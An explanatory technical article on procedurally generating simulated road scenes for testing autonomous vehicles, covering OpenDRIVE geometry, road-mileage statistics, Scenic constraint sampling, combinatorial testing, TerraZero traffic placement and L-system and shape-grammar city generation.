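# Procedural Generation of Simulated Test Scenes for Autonomous Vehicles

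## What a simulated test scene contains and why scenes are generated

Procedural generation creates content with an algorithm, usually from rules, parameters and random numbers, instead of by hand. Engineers who develop autonomous vehicles use it to produce the simulated roads, towns, traffic and weather in which they test driving software. The program that produces this content is called a generator.

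One of the simplest tests of this kind checks lane keeping. The driving system, which is the software under test, steers, brakes and accelerates a simulated car. It has to drive the car from one end of a road it has never driven to the other without leaving its lane. The simulator computes how the car responds to the steering, its new position on the road, and what its camera would record from there. The driving system receives the new image and steers again, many times a second.

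The test runs in a closed loop because each steering command changes the next image. Playing back a recorded drive, called "log replay", is not closed-loop. If the software steers left where the human driver steered right, the recorded images still continue to the right, so the test cannot show where the car would have gone. Mütsch, Gremmelmaier and colleagues (2023), in *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation*, put log replay at level 0 of their scale of simulators and hesitate to call it simulation.

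A test also needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether a simulated drive passed or failed. For lane keeping, a common rule is to fail a drive if more than a set share of the car leaves its lane, which is called an out-of-bounds failure. A car that clips the line in a tight bend fails with a limit of 10 per cent but passes with a limit of 90 per cent.

*6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines a scene as a snapshot of the environment and a scenario as how such snapshots develop over time. In the lane-keeping test, the initial scene is the road, its markings, the daylight and the waiting car, and the scenario is that scene together with the drive. A generator typically makes the initial scene, perhaps with instructions for other vehicles, and the closed loop produces the rest of the scenario.

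### The layers of a scene

A city street holds far more than an empty test road, and researchers sort its contents into layers. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, use five:

- the road itself, meaning its shape and how its parts connect
- traffic infrastructure, such as signs and signals
- temporary changes to the road and its signs, such as roadworks
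- objects, including cars, trucks and cyclists
- the environment, chiefly weather and light

They draw the line between permanent and temporary at one day, so a construction site that stays for a month belongs with the infrastructure.

Researchers describing motorway scenarios for PEGASUS, a German research project, later added a sixth layer for digital information, such as map data and radio messages between vehicles. Scholtes and colleagues refined this six-layer scheme and extended it to urban traffic. They moved permanent signs and signals into the road layer, gave buildings, vegetation and guardrails their own layer, and put the current state of traffic lights in the digital layer. They compare the scheme to a board game, with the lower three layers as the board, the moving objects as the pieces, and weather and data above both. They also criticize successive papers for moving things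 between layers. Lane markings, for instance, are grouped with the road in some versions and with the signs in others, so a layer's number is ambiguous unless the scheme is named.

A procedural generator can fill all five of the original layers, but the work differs greatly between them. A program can set the rain, fog and height of the sun by drawing a few random numbers. Other vehicles need positions and manoeuvres that make sense on the road, and a road network needs a structure in which every lane leads somewhere. *ROADGEN* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites two surveys of the field to report that most methods for generating scenarios vary the traffic and the weather, while few vary the roads, signs and temporary changes to them. These differences in the work involved may be part of the reason.

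The layers also depend on one another. Bagschik and colleagues give the example of German motorways, where separate speed limits for individual lanes require at least three lanes in each direction. A program that chooses the road and signs independently will eventually place three such signs over two lanes. In an earlier project, the same researchers combined database entries to generate scenes for an unmanned protective vehicle for the hard shoulder, and many of the scenes were physically impossible or unreasonable.

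The layers a test needs depend on the software being tested. Software that only plans a path can be tested without buildings or weather, because neither changes the positions it receives. A system that finds its lane from camera images needs both, because a building's shadow or a wet road may hide a lane marking.

### How a file describes a road

A driving test needs a lane-level map, which gives each lane's shape, markings and connections to other lanes. The most common format for exchanging such maps between simulators is OpenDRIVE, an XML file format that the standards organisation ASAM maintains.

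Every road in OpenDRIVE has one reference line, usually along its middle. The file builds this line from a short list of shapes. A straight line has zero curvature. An arc has constant curvature, equal to one divided by its radius. Along a spiral, also called a clothoid, the curvature changes linearly with distance:

κ(s) = κ₀ + (κ₁ − κ₀) · s / L

Here s is the distance from the start of the spiral, L is its length, and κ₀ and κ₁ are the curvatures at its two ends. The format also allows cubic polynomials for shapes that lines, arcs and spirals do not fit. Where a straight line runs directly into an arc, the curvature jumps, and a car could follow the path exactly only by turning its wheels instantly. ASAM's *9.1 Introduction to geometries*, a chapter of the standard, therefore advises placing a spiral between the two.

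A road might run straight for 100 metres, tighten over a 30-metre spiral to a radius of 50 metres, hold that radius for 40 metres and straighten again over a second 30-metre spiral. The change of direction in each section equals its average curvature times its length. The arc has a curvature of 1/50 = 0.02 per metre, so it turns the road by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 radians. Each spiral averages half that curvature and turns the road by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 radians. The total is 1.4 radians, or about 80 degrees. Four lengths and one radius describe this fairly sharp bend, and a generator can make a different one by changing any of the five numbers.

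Everything else is positioned relative to the reference line. The coordinate s measures distance along it and t measures distance to the side, so a lane is a strip between two values of t, and a sign's position is a pair of s and t values. Roads are joined end to end by listing a predecessor and a successor for each. Where three or more roads meet, the file defines a junction. *Procedural Generation of High-Definition Road Networks for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Muktadir, Jawad and colleagues, 2023) describes its parts: incoming roads lead up to the junction, connecting roads cross its interior, and lane links record which lane continues into which. A simple four-way crossroads where traffic may leave by any other arm needs twelve paths through the middle. If a link is missing, a simulated car has no lane to continue into, even if the junction looks correct when drawn.

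OpenDRIVE does not describe moving traffic, which ASAM covers in a companion format, OpenSCENARIO. OpenDRIVE also contains little information about what things look like, so a separate tool has to turn the description into a 3D world with asphalt and trees. Some driving systems also need their own map. Yang and colleagues therefore export each generated road both as a 3D scene for the simulator and as a map for the driving system, and the two have to match.

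### Why road driving alone cannot establish safety

Testers could instead drive real cars on real roads until they had enough data to show how safe the cars are. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that would take. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

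The simplest case assumes a car that never fails during the test. If the chance of a failure on any one mile is F, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no worse than F, this probability has to fall to 5 per cent, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F), or roughly 3 divided by F. At the human fatality rate, that is 275 million miles. Real cars do fail, and estimating their failure rate to within 20 per cent requires about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 observed deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for injuries and crashes.

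| What the miles are to show | Fatalities (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

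All rows use 95 per cent confidence. The last row also uses 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 518 years to cover the 11 billion miles.

Papers on testing have long cited that last figure, often without its qualifications. Yang and colleagues, for example, give it as the distance needed to show that autonomous vehicles are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The original claim concerns only deaths, and showing a 20 per cent reduction in crashes would take less than a hundredth of the distance. The requirement also rises to 215 billion miles for a 5 per cent reduction in deaths and falls steeply for larger reductions.

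A decade later, these numbers can be compared with the record of a real fleet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. It still does not have enough miles for a significant result on deaths. The pessimism of 2016 has therefore not held for injuries, where the improvement was much larger than 20 per cent, but it has held so far for deaths.

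Even a good record of this kind can be compiled only after the cars are on the road. It pools miles from many versions of the software, because splitting them by version would weaken the statistics, so it can't show that next month's update is safe. It also covers only the places where the fleet drives. The cities in Waymo's comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither side of the comparison includes driving in snow.

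Unusual roads raise the same difficulty. Muktadir and colleagues describe a granite boulder in Yosemite Valley that five Teslas on Autopilot had hit by July 2021. A two-lane, one-way road splits there, with one side curving left, and the boulder lies where a car ends up if it misses the split. Few test fleets would pass that spot often. In a simulator, a tester can run the software through a hundred such forks in an afternoon, if a person or program has built them. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that should supplement road driving, but they warn that uncertainty about safety may remain.

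### Three sources of scenes

A person models a hand-built scene in an editor such as RoadRunner, a commercial program for drawing roads. The modeller has full control and can copy the Yosemite fork, including the boulder. But modelling takes time, so test teams have few such scenes, and these contain only the difficulties that the modeller thought of. Similarly, Bagschik and colleagues note that experts are good at naming critical situations for lists of test scenarios, but that nobody can guarantee the lists are complete.

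An imported scene comes from map data or recordings of a real place, so its road layout is real. But public maps such as OpenStreetMap usually lack data on which lanes connect, and roads break off at the edge of the selected area, so people have to repair the imported scene by hand. Conversion can also lose detail. Muktadir and colleagues mention one method that reduces every intersection to a simple convex polygon. Finally, an imported scene contains only what existed at the chosen location when it was surveyed.

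Once a generator exists, it can produce scenes with little effort and vary them endlessly. The lanes in these scenes connect because the program builds the connections along with the roads. However, the generator cannot produce features that the programmer left out. A generator whose pieces do not include a fork in a one-way road will never recreate the Yosemite accident. According to Muktadir and colleagues, earlier generators failed to vary both the curvature and the angle of the turning lanes inside an intersection, so a test with thousands of their intersections would still miss many real ones. The method also does not guarantee that a generated road resembles one that an engineer would build.

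In practice, people combine these sources. A generator can start from the main roads of a real town, and a person can touch up its output in an editor.

### From games to vehicle testing

Procedural generation developed in computer games and computer graphics. *Beneath Apple Manor* (1978) and *Rogue* (1980) generated a new dungeon for every game. Other early games used the technique to save memory by storing a short number, the seed, from which the algorithm could rebuild an entire world. Graphics programmers later generated textures, landscapes and cities. Procedural road networks come mainly from this work on virtual cities. Programmers generated the streets using methods such as L-systems, which are sets of rules that repeatedly replace one symbol with others.

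Streets in a game mostly have to look right, but streets in a driving test must also give every lane a legal continuation. Generators for testing driving software appeared much later than those for games. AsFault, which searches for roads on which a driving system leaves its lane, dates from 2019, and PGDrive, a simulator that joins randomly chosen road pieces, dates from 2020. The seed is as useful to testers as to game programmers, because a tester who finds a failure can rebuild the same scene from this one number and try again after a repair, as long as the generator hasn't changed.

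### The working sequence

Work with generated scenes follows six steps: specify, generate, check, simulate, measure and interpret. For the lane-keeping test, the tester might first specify roads of 200 to 500 metres with two lanes, no bend tighter than a 20-metre radius, and dry daylight. The generator then produces roads within those limits. It may draw numbers at random. A search-based generator scores each earlier drive with a fitness function, such as the car's greatest distance from the middle of its lane, and builds the next roads from those where the car scored worst. A learned generator uses machine learning to fit the distribution of its output to data.

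Some of the roads will cross themselves or bend more sharply than any car can turn. The check removes these roads because a failure on them would not be evidence of a fault in the software. The remaining scenes are valid, meaning that they meet stated geometric and traffic requirements so that a failure in them counts. The yield is the share of all attempts that produce valid scenes. The driving system then drives each valid road in the simulator, and the oracle records a pass or a failure.

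The measuring step determines coverage, which is how much of the specified space of roads, or of the different ways to fail, the tests have reached. A thousand tests on gentle left-hand bends would have very low coverage. Interpreting the results comes last and is the hardest step to automate. If the car left its lane on 40 of 1,000 generated roads, that proportion describes only the generated roads and cannot be used as a rate of failures per mile in traffic. Whether a real car would leave its lane on the same bends depends on the reality gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and on a real road.

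## Specifying what may vary and placing traffic under constraints

Before a generator can produce scenes to test whether a driving system copes with sharp bends in heavy traffic, someone must decide how sharp the bends are, how heavy the traffic is, and what else may vary. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (Babikian, Semeráth and Varró, 2023) follows Menzel and colleagues in describing scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario uses words such as "sharp" and "close behind". A logical scenario gives each word a range of numbers, sometimes with a probability distribution over the range. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single number, and it is the only kind that simulators can run.

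For the bend in traffic, the tester might choose these parameters and ranges:

- bend radius, 20 to 60 metres
- traffic density, 20 to 50 vehicles per kilometre
- distance to the vehicle ahead, 8 to 40 metres
- speed of the traffic, 5 to 15 metres per second

If the tester sets only a range for each parameter, some combinations can be physically impossible. A car that takes a bend of 20-metre radius at 15 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 15²/20, or about 11 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can supply. The tester therefore adds constraints, such as one that links speed to radius. Finally, the tester chooses a sampling distribution, which sets how often each value comes up.

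Each choice can decide the result. Babikian and colleagues give an example in which the driving system is following a vehicle that brakes abruptly when another car cuts in front of it. The driving system crashes if it starts close behind, but if it starts far behind, the vehicle ahead has time to slow down and nobody crashes, even though every other driver behaves identically. A tester who fixed the distance at 40 metres would record a pass and miss the crash.

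### Hard and soft constraints in Scenic

A hard constraint must hold in every scene. For example, two cars may not overlap, because the test would begin with a collision that no driver could have avoided. A soft constraint has to hold only in most scenes. Most cars roughly follow their lane, but requiring this of every car would exclude badly parked cars and drifting drivers, which are good tests.

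Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for describing scenes, supports both kinds. As Fremont, Kim and colleagues explain in *Scenic*, a program defines a distribution over scenes, and each run draws one. They first described the language in 2018, and it is still in use. The programs in *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, give quantities such as target speed and braking force as ranges. Scenic can pass the resulting scenes to several simulators.

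The program below adapts one of Fremont and colleagues' examples, a badly parked car. It leaves out the opening line, which loads the map and the definition of a car.

```
ego = Car
kerbPoint = OrientedPoint on visible curb
gap = Range(0.2, 0.6)
tilt = Range(10, 20) deg
parked = Car left of kerbPoint by gap, facing tilt relative to roadDirection
require (distance to parked) < 30
require[0.8] (distance to parked) < 15
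```

The first line creates the car under test, which Scenic always calls `ego`. The program gives it no position, so Scenic by default places it at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The second line picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible from that car. The next two lines draw a gap of 20 to 60 centimetres and an angle of 10 to 20 degrees, with every value in each range equally likely.

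The fifth line places the parked car so that its right-hand side is `gap` metres from the kerb, and turns it by `tilt` from the direction of the road. The program does not name a model of car, so Scenic picks one at random. The car's width depends on the model, and the position of its centre depends on the width. Scenic works out the order of these dependencies automatically.

The sixth line is a hard constraint that the parked car must be within 30 metres. The last is a soft constraint with a probability of 0.8. Scenic also applies three hard constraints automatically: every object must lie inside the mapped area, no two objects may overlap, and each must be visible from the car under test. Testers can switch off the visibility rule for a single object, such as a car that starts out hidden and pulls out later.

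Fremont and colleagues define a soft constraint as a hard one that applies only with a stated probability, and conclude that the condition holds in at least that share of scenes. Whether it does depends on when the program makes the random choice. Suppose the stated probability is 0.8 and 30 per cent of otherwise valid draws put the parked car within 15 metres, as the constraint requires. If the program decides once per scene whether to apply the constraint, the condition holds in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 86 per cent of scenes. If it decided again after every rejected draw, the share would be 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 68 per cent, because the program accepts every otherwise valid draw when it does not apply the constraint.

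Scenic programs can also describe movement. For example, a program can make a car wait until the car under test is within 15 metres and then start to follow its lane. It can also require a constraint to hold throughout the drive. If the constraint is broken partway through, Scenic has to discard the simulation, which wastes the computation already done.

Some researchers now use language models to write these programs. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) argues that writing them by hand is hard to scale, and turns descriptions in ordinary language into constraints. In *David vs. Goliath* (2025), models of different sizes write Scenic scripts. A person still has to check that the script matches the question, because Scenic fills in anything the script leaves open with random values, and the scenes will look plausible whether or not it does.

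### How the sampler finds a valid scene

Scenic's basic method is rejection sampling. The sampler draws a value for everything random in the program, checks the constraints, and discards the whole draw if any of them fails, repeating until a draw passes. The method's main advantage is that the accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program defines.

Rejection sampling wastes draws. If 2 per cent of random draws satisfy every constraint, a valid scene takes 1/0.02 = 50 draws on average, and about one scene in twenty takes more than 150. That is tolerable when a draw involves only a few coordinates and some geometry. But the probabilities multiply as vehicles are added. If each vehicle has a one-in-ten chance of landing in an acceptable place, given the vehicles already there, three vehicles need 1,000 draws on average and six need a million. If the constraints contradict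 each other, no draw can satisfy them and the sampler never stops.

Pruning reduces the waste by removing hopeless positions before the first draw. Scenic has four ways of doing this:

- **Containment:** the centre of a car 1.8 metres wide must be at least 0.9 metres from the edge of the road. On a road 7 metres wide, this rules out about a quarter of the positions.
- **Orientation:** if two cars must face each other within 30 metres, the sampler can ignore any stretch of road with no oncoming lane that close.
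- **Size:** if a group of cars is too wide for a narrow road, that road matters only where another road is near enough to hold the rest of the group.
- **Reachability:** a car that must enter a junction within 5 seconds, at no more than 12 metres per second, has to start within 60 metres of it.

None of these steps removes a valid scene, so the distribution stays the same. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable program they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took at most a few seconds, and that pruning could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

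Babikian and colleagues got much worse results with Scenic. They generated random scenes with two, three or four vehicles on three maps, listed every relation that held between the vehicles (ahead, to the left, close, visible), and used each list as the specification for a new scene. For each combination of map and number of vehicles, they tried ten specifications ten times each, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt. With four vehicles, three variants of Scenic almost never succeeded, while the researchers' own method succeeded in 56 to 75 per cent of attempts. With two vehicles, Scenic was 13 to 141 times faster than their method, depending on the variant.

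These specifications are tighter than most testers would write. Scenic also could not express some of the relations, so the researchers checked those only after it had produced a scene. The two findings are compatible because rejection works well for loose descriptions but fails for detailed ones.

Babikian and colleagues use a search instead of rejection sampling. A rejection sampler discards any draw that violates a constraint, whether a car is half a metre out of place or on the wrong street. The search measures how far each constraint is from being met and builds the next attempts from the best earlier ones. Its median time per successful four-vehicle scene ranged from 29 to 233 seconds, depending on the map.

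Logic solvers can replace random sampling for part of the problem. In *Automatic Generation of Test-cases of Increasing Complexity for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, Karimi and Duggirala (2022) write traffic rules as logical statements, for example that a vehicle arriving at a stop sign must stop. Once they fix which lanes two cars enter and leave, the events at the intersection can happen in only a finite number of orders. The solver goes through all of them, which random sampling cannot guarantee. It cannot cover every speed and position, because these have infinitely many values. In tests generated this way, the autopilot built into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, broke traffic rules and hit other cars.

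A sampler can instead place one vehicle at a time and retry only the vehicle that doesn't fit. The six vehicles that needed a million draws when placed together then need about 60. However, the scenes follow a slightly different distribution, and the early vehicles may leave no room for the later ones.

Rejection can also change the mix of scenes without anyone noticing. Suppose a generator picks either 5 or 20 cars with equal probability, and that half of its 5-car draws are valid but only 1 per cent of its 20-car draws are. If it redraws the number of cars after each rejection, about 2 per cent of the finished scenes contain 20 cars, instead of the intended half. Choosing the number of cars first, and redrawing only their placement until it is valid, keeps the intended mix.

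### The car-detection experiments

Fremont and colleagues tested Scenic on SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in images. The images came from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where a plugin placed the cars and set the weather and time of day. The experiments are from Scenic's first years and SqueezeDet is an old network, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute scores. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the network finds.

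The researchers wrote four general programs, for scenes with one to four cars, and trained the network on 1,000 images from each. They then made special test sets by fixing the time and weather. Precision was 83.1 per cent on general scenes, 85.7 per cent at noon in sunshine and 72.8 per cent at midnight in rain. Recall hardly changed, at 94.3 per cent in the good conditions and 92.8 per cent in the bad ones. On rainy nights the network found nearly as many of the cars, but it drew more boxes that matched no car. The general test set did not reveal this weakness because rain was rarer than sunshine in the default settings. Since time and weather changed together, the experiment cannot show whether darkness or rain caused the drop in precision.

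Another experiment concerned cars that partly hide one another. The baseline was 5,000 images taken while the game's software drove at random. Fremont and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of these, 250 images, with Scenic images of overlapping cars, and averaged the results over eight training runs. Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent, with no loss on the original kind of image. The scores varied by several points between runs, so this gain alone is not very convincing. The appendix to *Scenic* (2020) reports a steadier measure, average precision, which rose from 61.7 to 65.8 with a spread of one or two points.

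The researchers also started from a single failure, an image of one car that the network took for three. They wrote programs that held most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, with 150 images for each program. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3 per cent, while changing only the background left it at 50.5 per cent. Further rounds pointed to three contributing factors: the model of car, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the original training images and trained the network again:

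| Replacement images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Scenic scenes with a car close to the camera | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| The same, viewed at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

A program that described the general problem improved the network, although recall fell by about one point. Copies of the one bad image made the network worse.

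All of these experiments used still images. Fremont and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, in which a simple driving program turned right while another car ran a red light. They varied the distance between the cars when the light changed, the other car's speed, and the junction. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the program came within 5 metres of the other car in about 21 per cent of cases on one map and 17 per cent on the other. Most failures occurred when the light changed with the cars 15 to 25 metres apart, and junctions with four-lane arms and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres were among the worst.

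Even with a hard constraint, any generator can misplace cars if its road map is wrong. In the image experiments, the game supplied no road map, so the researchers derived one from an overhead picture. Errors in that map put some cars on pavements, and people had to remove those images by hand.

### Choosing how often each value occurs

The simplest choice is uniform sampling, in which every value in a range is equally likely. The resulting mix of roads depends on which quantity the tester samples. If the radius of a bend is uniform between 20 and 500 metres, about 6 per cent of bends have a radius below 50 metres, but if the curvature is uniform over the same range of bends, more than 62 per cent do. A tester who reports failures on "uniformly sampled roads" therefore has to say which quantity was uniform.

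Sampling from observed traffic frequencies avoids that problem and gives a failure rate that is easier to relate to ordinary driving. But most ordinary driving is uneventful. If 5 per cent of driving takes place in heavy rain and 1 per cent on sharp bends, and the two are independent, 1,000 scenes will contain the combination 0.5 times on average. With five equally likely types of weather and five equally likely types of bend, it would appear about 40 times, but the tester would have to correct for the artificial frequencies to estimate a failure rate in traffic.

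Combinatorial testing aims to include every combination of values for any few parameters, regardless of how often those combinations occur. With eight parameters of five values each, testing every full combination would need 5⁸ = 390,625 scenes, or about nine months at one minute per scene. Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. There are 28 pairs of parameters with 25 pairs of values each, or 700 pairs of values in total. Each scene contains 28 of them, so the tester needs at least 700/28 = 25 scenes.

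No list of 25 scenes achieves this for eight parameters. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives bounds that put the minimum between 29 and 38, which is still far fewer scenes than testing every combination would take. With ten yes-or-no parameters, *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) covers every pair with 6 of the 1,024 possible tests. It also deals with forbidden pairs, which are common in driving scenes. The tester can't delete impossible scenes from a finished list, because in the eight-parameter example each deleted scene may be the only test of up to 27 other pairs.

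Pairwise testing can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as a tight bend, a wet road and a low sun. The eight parameters have 7,000 possible triples of values, and 38 scenes can contain at most 2,128 of them. How much this matters depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all involve no more than six. It therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. In this example, four-way coverage needs at least 5⁴ = 625 scenes.

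NIST drew this rule from studies of conventional software between 1999 and 2004, and it may not carry over to neural networks that process camera images. The SqueezeDet failure depended on at least three factors, counting only those the researchers thought to vary. Pairwise testing also does not cover values between the chosen five. If the car fails only on radii between 31 and 34 metres and the nearest tested values are 30 and 40, every test passes. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds boundary values to its two-way and three-way combinations, which helps at the ends of a range but not in the middle.

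Some testers combine the methods. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a procedure that first picks combinations of intervals and then draws exact numbers within them, often from real-world distributions. The road generator CRAG also applies combinatorial sampling to road shapes. Testers must still decide which parameters to include, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relays the criticism that combinatorial methods offer no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

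### TerraZero: recorded maps with generated traffic

A generator does not have to invent the roads as well as the traffic. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, take road maps from two public collections of recorded drives and from five CARLA towns, and fill them with new traffic. Their simulator has three ways of placing the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians it calls agents:

- **From logs:** agents start where the recording has them, with the same speed and destination.
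- **At random:** the program picks a number of agents, which may exceed the number in the recording, and places them on lanes at low speed. It retries each placement until the agent is on the road and touches nothing. It then picks a destination by following connected lanes forward.
- **As a mixture:** for each simulated environment, the program chooses between logged and random placement. One scene never contains both.

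Scripted additions make the scenes harder. They include parked vehicles, crashed cars, roadworks and pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

Wu and colleagues built TerraZero to train neural networks to drive by trial and error, without human examples. All the networks they report were trained using random placement only. One of them scored 70.87 out of 100 on InterPlan, a benchmark of unusual situations such as roadworks and accident sites, where the best earlier score was 63.66. That is a strong result for the trained driver, but it doesn't measure how well the scenes would expose faults in someone else's driving system.

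The placement methods can be used for testing with little change. Logged starts supply situations that random placement rarely produces, such as a car already at motorway speed in a merging lane, while random starts supply denser traffic than anyone recorded. A tester should report results for the two separately, because a combined failure rate depends on an arbitrary mixing ratio. If a driving system fails in 2 per cent of logged scenes and 10 per cent of random ones, an even mixture gives a failure rate of 6 per cent, while a mixture with nine logged scenes for every random one gives 2.8 per cent.

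TerraZero simulates positions and shapes rather than camera images, so it can test planning but not perception. Its default traffic lights in training run independently, so two crossing streams of traffic may both have green. This adds variety to training, but a crash at such a junction would be poor evidence of a fault in the driving system. A tester would want to use another TerraZero controller, which never gives conflicting movements a green light together.

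## Growing street networks and buildings from rewriting rules

TerraZero needs existing maps. To build a whole virtual city, graphics programmers had to generate the streets and buildings too, and many started from L-systems, a method for drawing plants. The biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced L-systems in 1968 to describe how simple organisms grow. An L-system uses rewriting rules to turn a short string of symbols into a long one that a program can draw.

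### Deriving an L-system by hand

An L-system consists of an alphabet of symbols, a starting string and a set of rewriting rules. In each step, the program applies the rules to every symbol in the string at the same time. Symbols without a rule stay the same.

Suppose the alphabet is F, +, −, [ and ], the starting string is F, and the only rule is:

F → F[+F]F[−F]F

The first step replaces the single F with the right-hand side of the rule, which contains five. The second step replaces each of those five in the same way:

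```
F[+F]F[−F]F[+F[+F]F[−F]F]F[+F]F[−F]F[−F[+F]F[−F]F]F[+F]F[−F]F
```

This string contains 25 F's, the next contains 125, and the string after n steps contains 5ⁿ.

To draw the string, the program reads it from left to right and moves an imaginary pen. F draws one segment forward, + turns the pen left by a fixed angle, and − turns it right by the same angle. An opening bracket stores the pen's position and direction, and the closing bracket restores them. After the first step, the drawing is a straight line of three segments, with a branch to the left after the first segment and one to the right after the second. If the angle is 90 degrees, it looks like a main road with two side streets. The second step replaces each of the five segments with a copy of that figure, so the side streets get side streets of their own.

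This rule always gives the same drawing. A programmer can add variety by writing several rules for one symbol and having the program choose between them at random, or by attaching numbers, such as a length and an angle, to each symbol.

The drawing has a serious defect as a street network: its branches never rejoin, so there is only one route between any two places. After three steps it has 62 places where a branch leaves a road and 63 dead ends, not counting the starting point. Even if two branches crossed on the page, the string would contain no record of the crossing, and a simulated car could not turn from one into the other.

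### Parish and Müller's city method

Parish and Müller (2001), in *Procedural Modeling of Cities*, solved this problem with a program called CityEngine. Its input is a set of images that map water, height above sea level, population density and similar features of the area. It grows two kinds of road: highways, which connect centres of population, and streets, which fill the areas between them. Each new piece of road goes through three stages:

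1. The rewriting rules add a segment and two possible side branches, but leave their lengths and directions blank.
2. A function for global goals fills in the blanks, using population density and the street pattern of the district.
3. A function for local constraints compares the segment with its surroundings. It adjusts the segment if necessary, or marks it as failed so that another rule deletes it.

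This separation keeps the rules short. Nine rules were enough for all of Parish and Müller's road maps, and a programmer can add a new constraint without rewriting any of them.

To choose a highway's direction, the program sends out rays from the end of the road and samples the population density along each one. It divides each sample by its distance and adds up the results:

score = Σ pᵢ / dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the density at sample i and dᵢ is its distance from the end of the road. Suppose the densities along a ray to the north are 20, 20 and 20 at distances of 1, 2 and 4 kilometres, and those along a ray to the east are 0, 10 and 100 at the same distances. The scores are 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 for north and 0 + 5 + 25 = 30 for east. The highway therefore goes north to the nearby suburb, although the larger centre lies to the east.

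Streets mostly follow a pattern. The New York pattern produces rectangular blocks of limited size, and the Paris pattern arranges highways around a centre. In the San Francisco pattern, roads avoid climbing, and short steep streets connect different levels. Without a pattern, roads follow the population, as in the old parts of many cities. Where patterns overlap, the program takes a weighted average of their values, so one district blends into the next.

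The local constraints deal first with water and parks. If a segment ends in a lake, the program shortens or rotates it until it fits, which produces roads that follow the shore. A highway may cross a limited stretch of water, and the program marks that stretch for a bridge. Next, the program looks for other roads. If the new segment crosses an existing road, the program cuts the segment off there and creates a crossing. If the segment stops just short of a road or crossing, the program extends it to meet the other road.

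These checks turn a branching drawing into a network. A connected network with E segments and N end points and junctions has E − N + 1 independent loops. The three-step drawing above has 125 segments and 126 points, so it has no loops. A ten-by-ten grid of blocks has 220 segments and 121 points, so it has 100 loops, one for each block. Every time a growing street joins an existing one, it closes another loop. But a rule that reads only the symbols in a string cannot detect that two streets are close together on the map, because they may be thousands of symbols apart. Parish and Müller found no earlier L-system whose branches formed closed loops, although someone had used a similar idea to generate blood vessels.

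CityEngine treats each area enclosed by a loop of roads as a block, divides it repeatedly until the building lots are small enough, and discards any lot without street access.

Parish and Müller tried the method on Manhattan, using no pattern for the oldest part of the island and the New York pattern for the rest. On 2001 hardware, the program generated the streets in under ten seconds and about 13,000 buildings in roughly ten minutes. The bridges it proposed were close to the real ones. However, the researchers judged the result by comparing it with a real map, which shows that the layout looks right but not that traffic could use it. They did not model traffic flow or street capacity.

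### From an empty lot to its windows

L-systems work less well for buildings. *Instant Architecture* (Wonka et al., 2003) argues that L-systems simulate growth in open space, whereas a building has to fit within strict limits. A shape grammar avoids this problem by rewriting shapes instead of symbols. Its most useful rule for façades is the split, which divides a shape into smaller ones that fill it exactly. Grammars built around such rules are called split grammars.

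Müller, Wonka and colleagues (2006), in *Procedural Modeling of Buildings*, combined splits with rules for solid volumes in a grammar called CGA shape, and built it into CityEngine. The rules below condense two of their examples into ordinary words, with invented sizes:

```
footprint → extrude to 12 m: volume, with a roof on top
volume    → take the side faces: facade
facade    → repeat upwards, about 3 m each: floor
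floor     → repeat sideways, about 3 m each: tile
tile      → split sideways, rest | 1.2 m | rest: wall | opening | wall
opening   → split upwards, 2 parts | 1.5 m | 1 part: wall | window | wall
```

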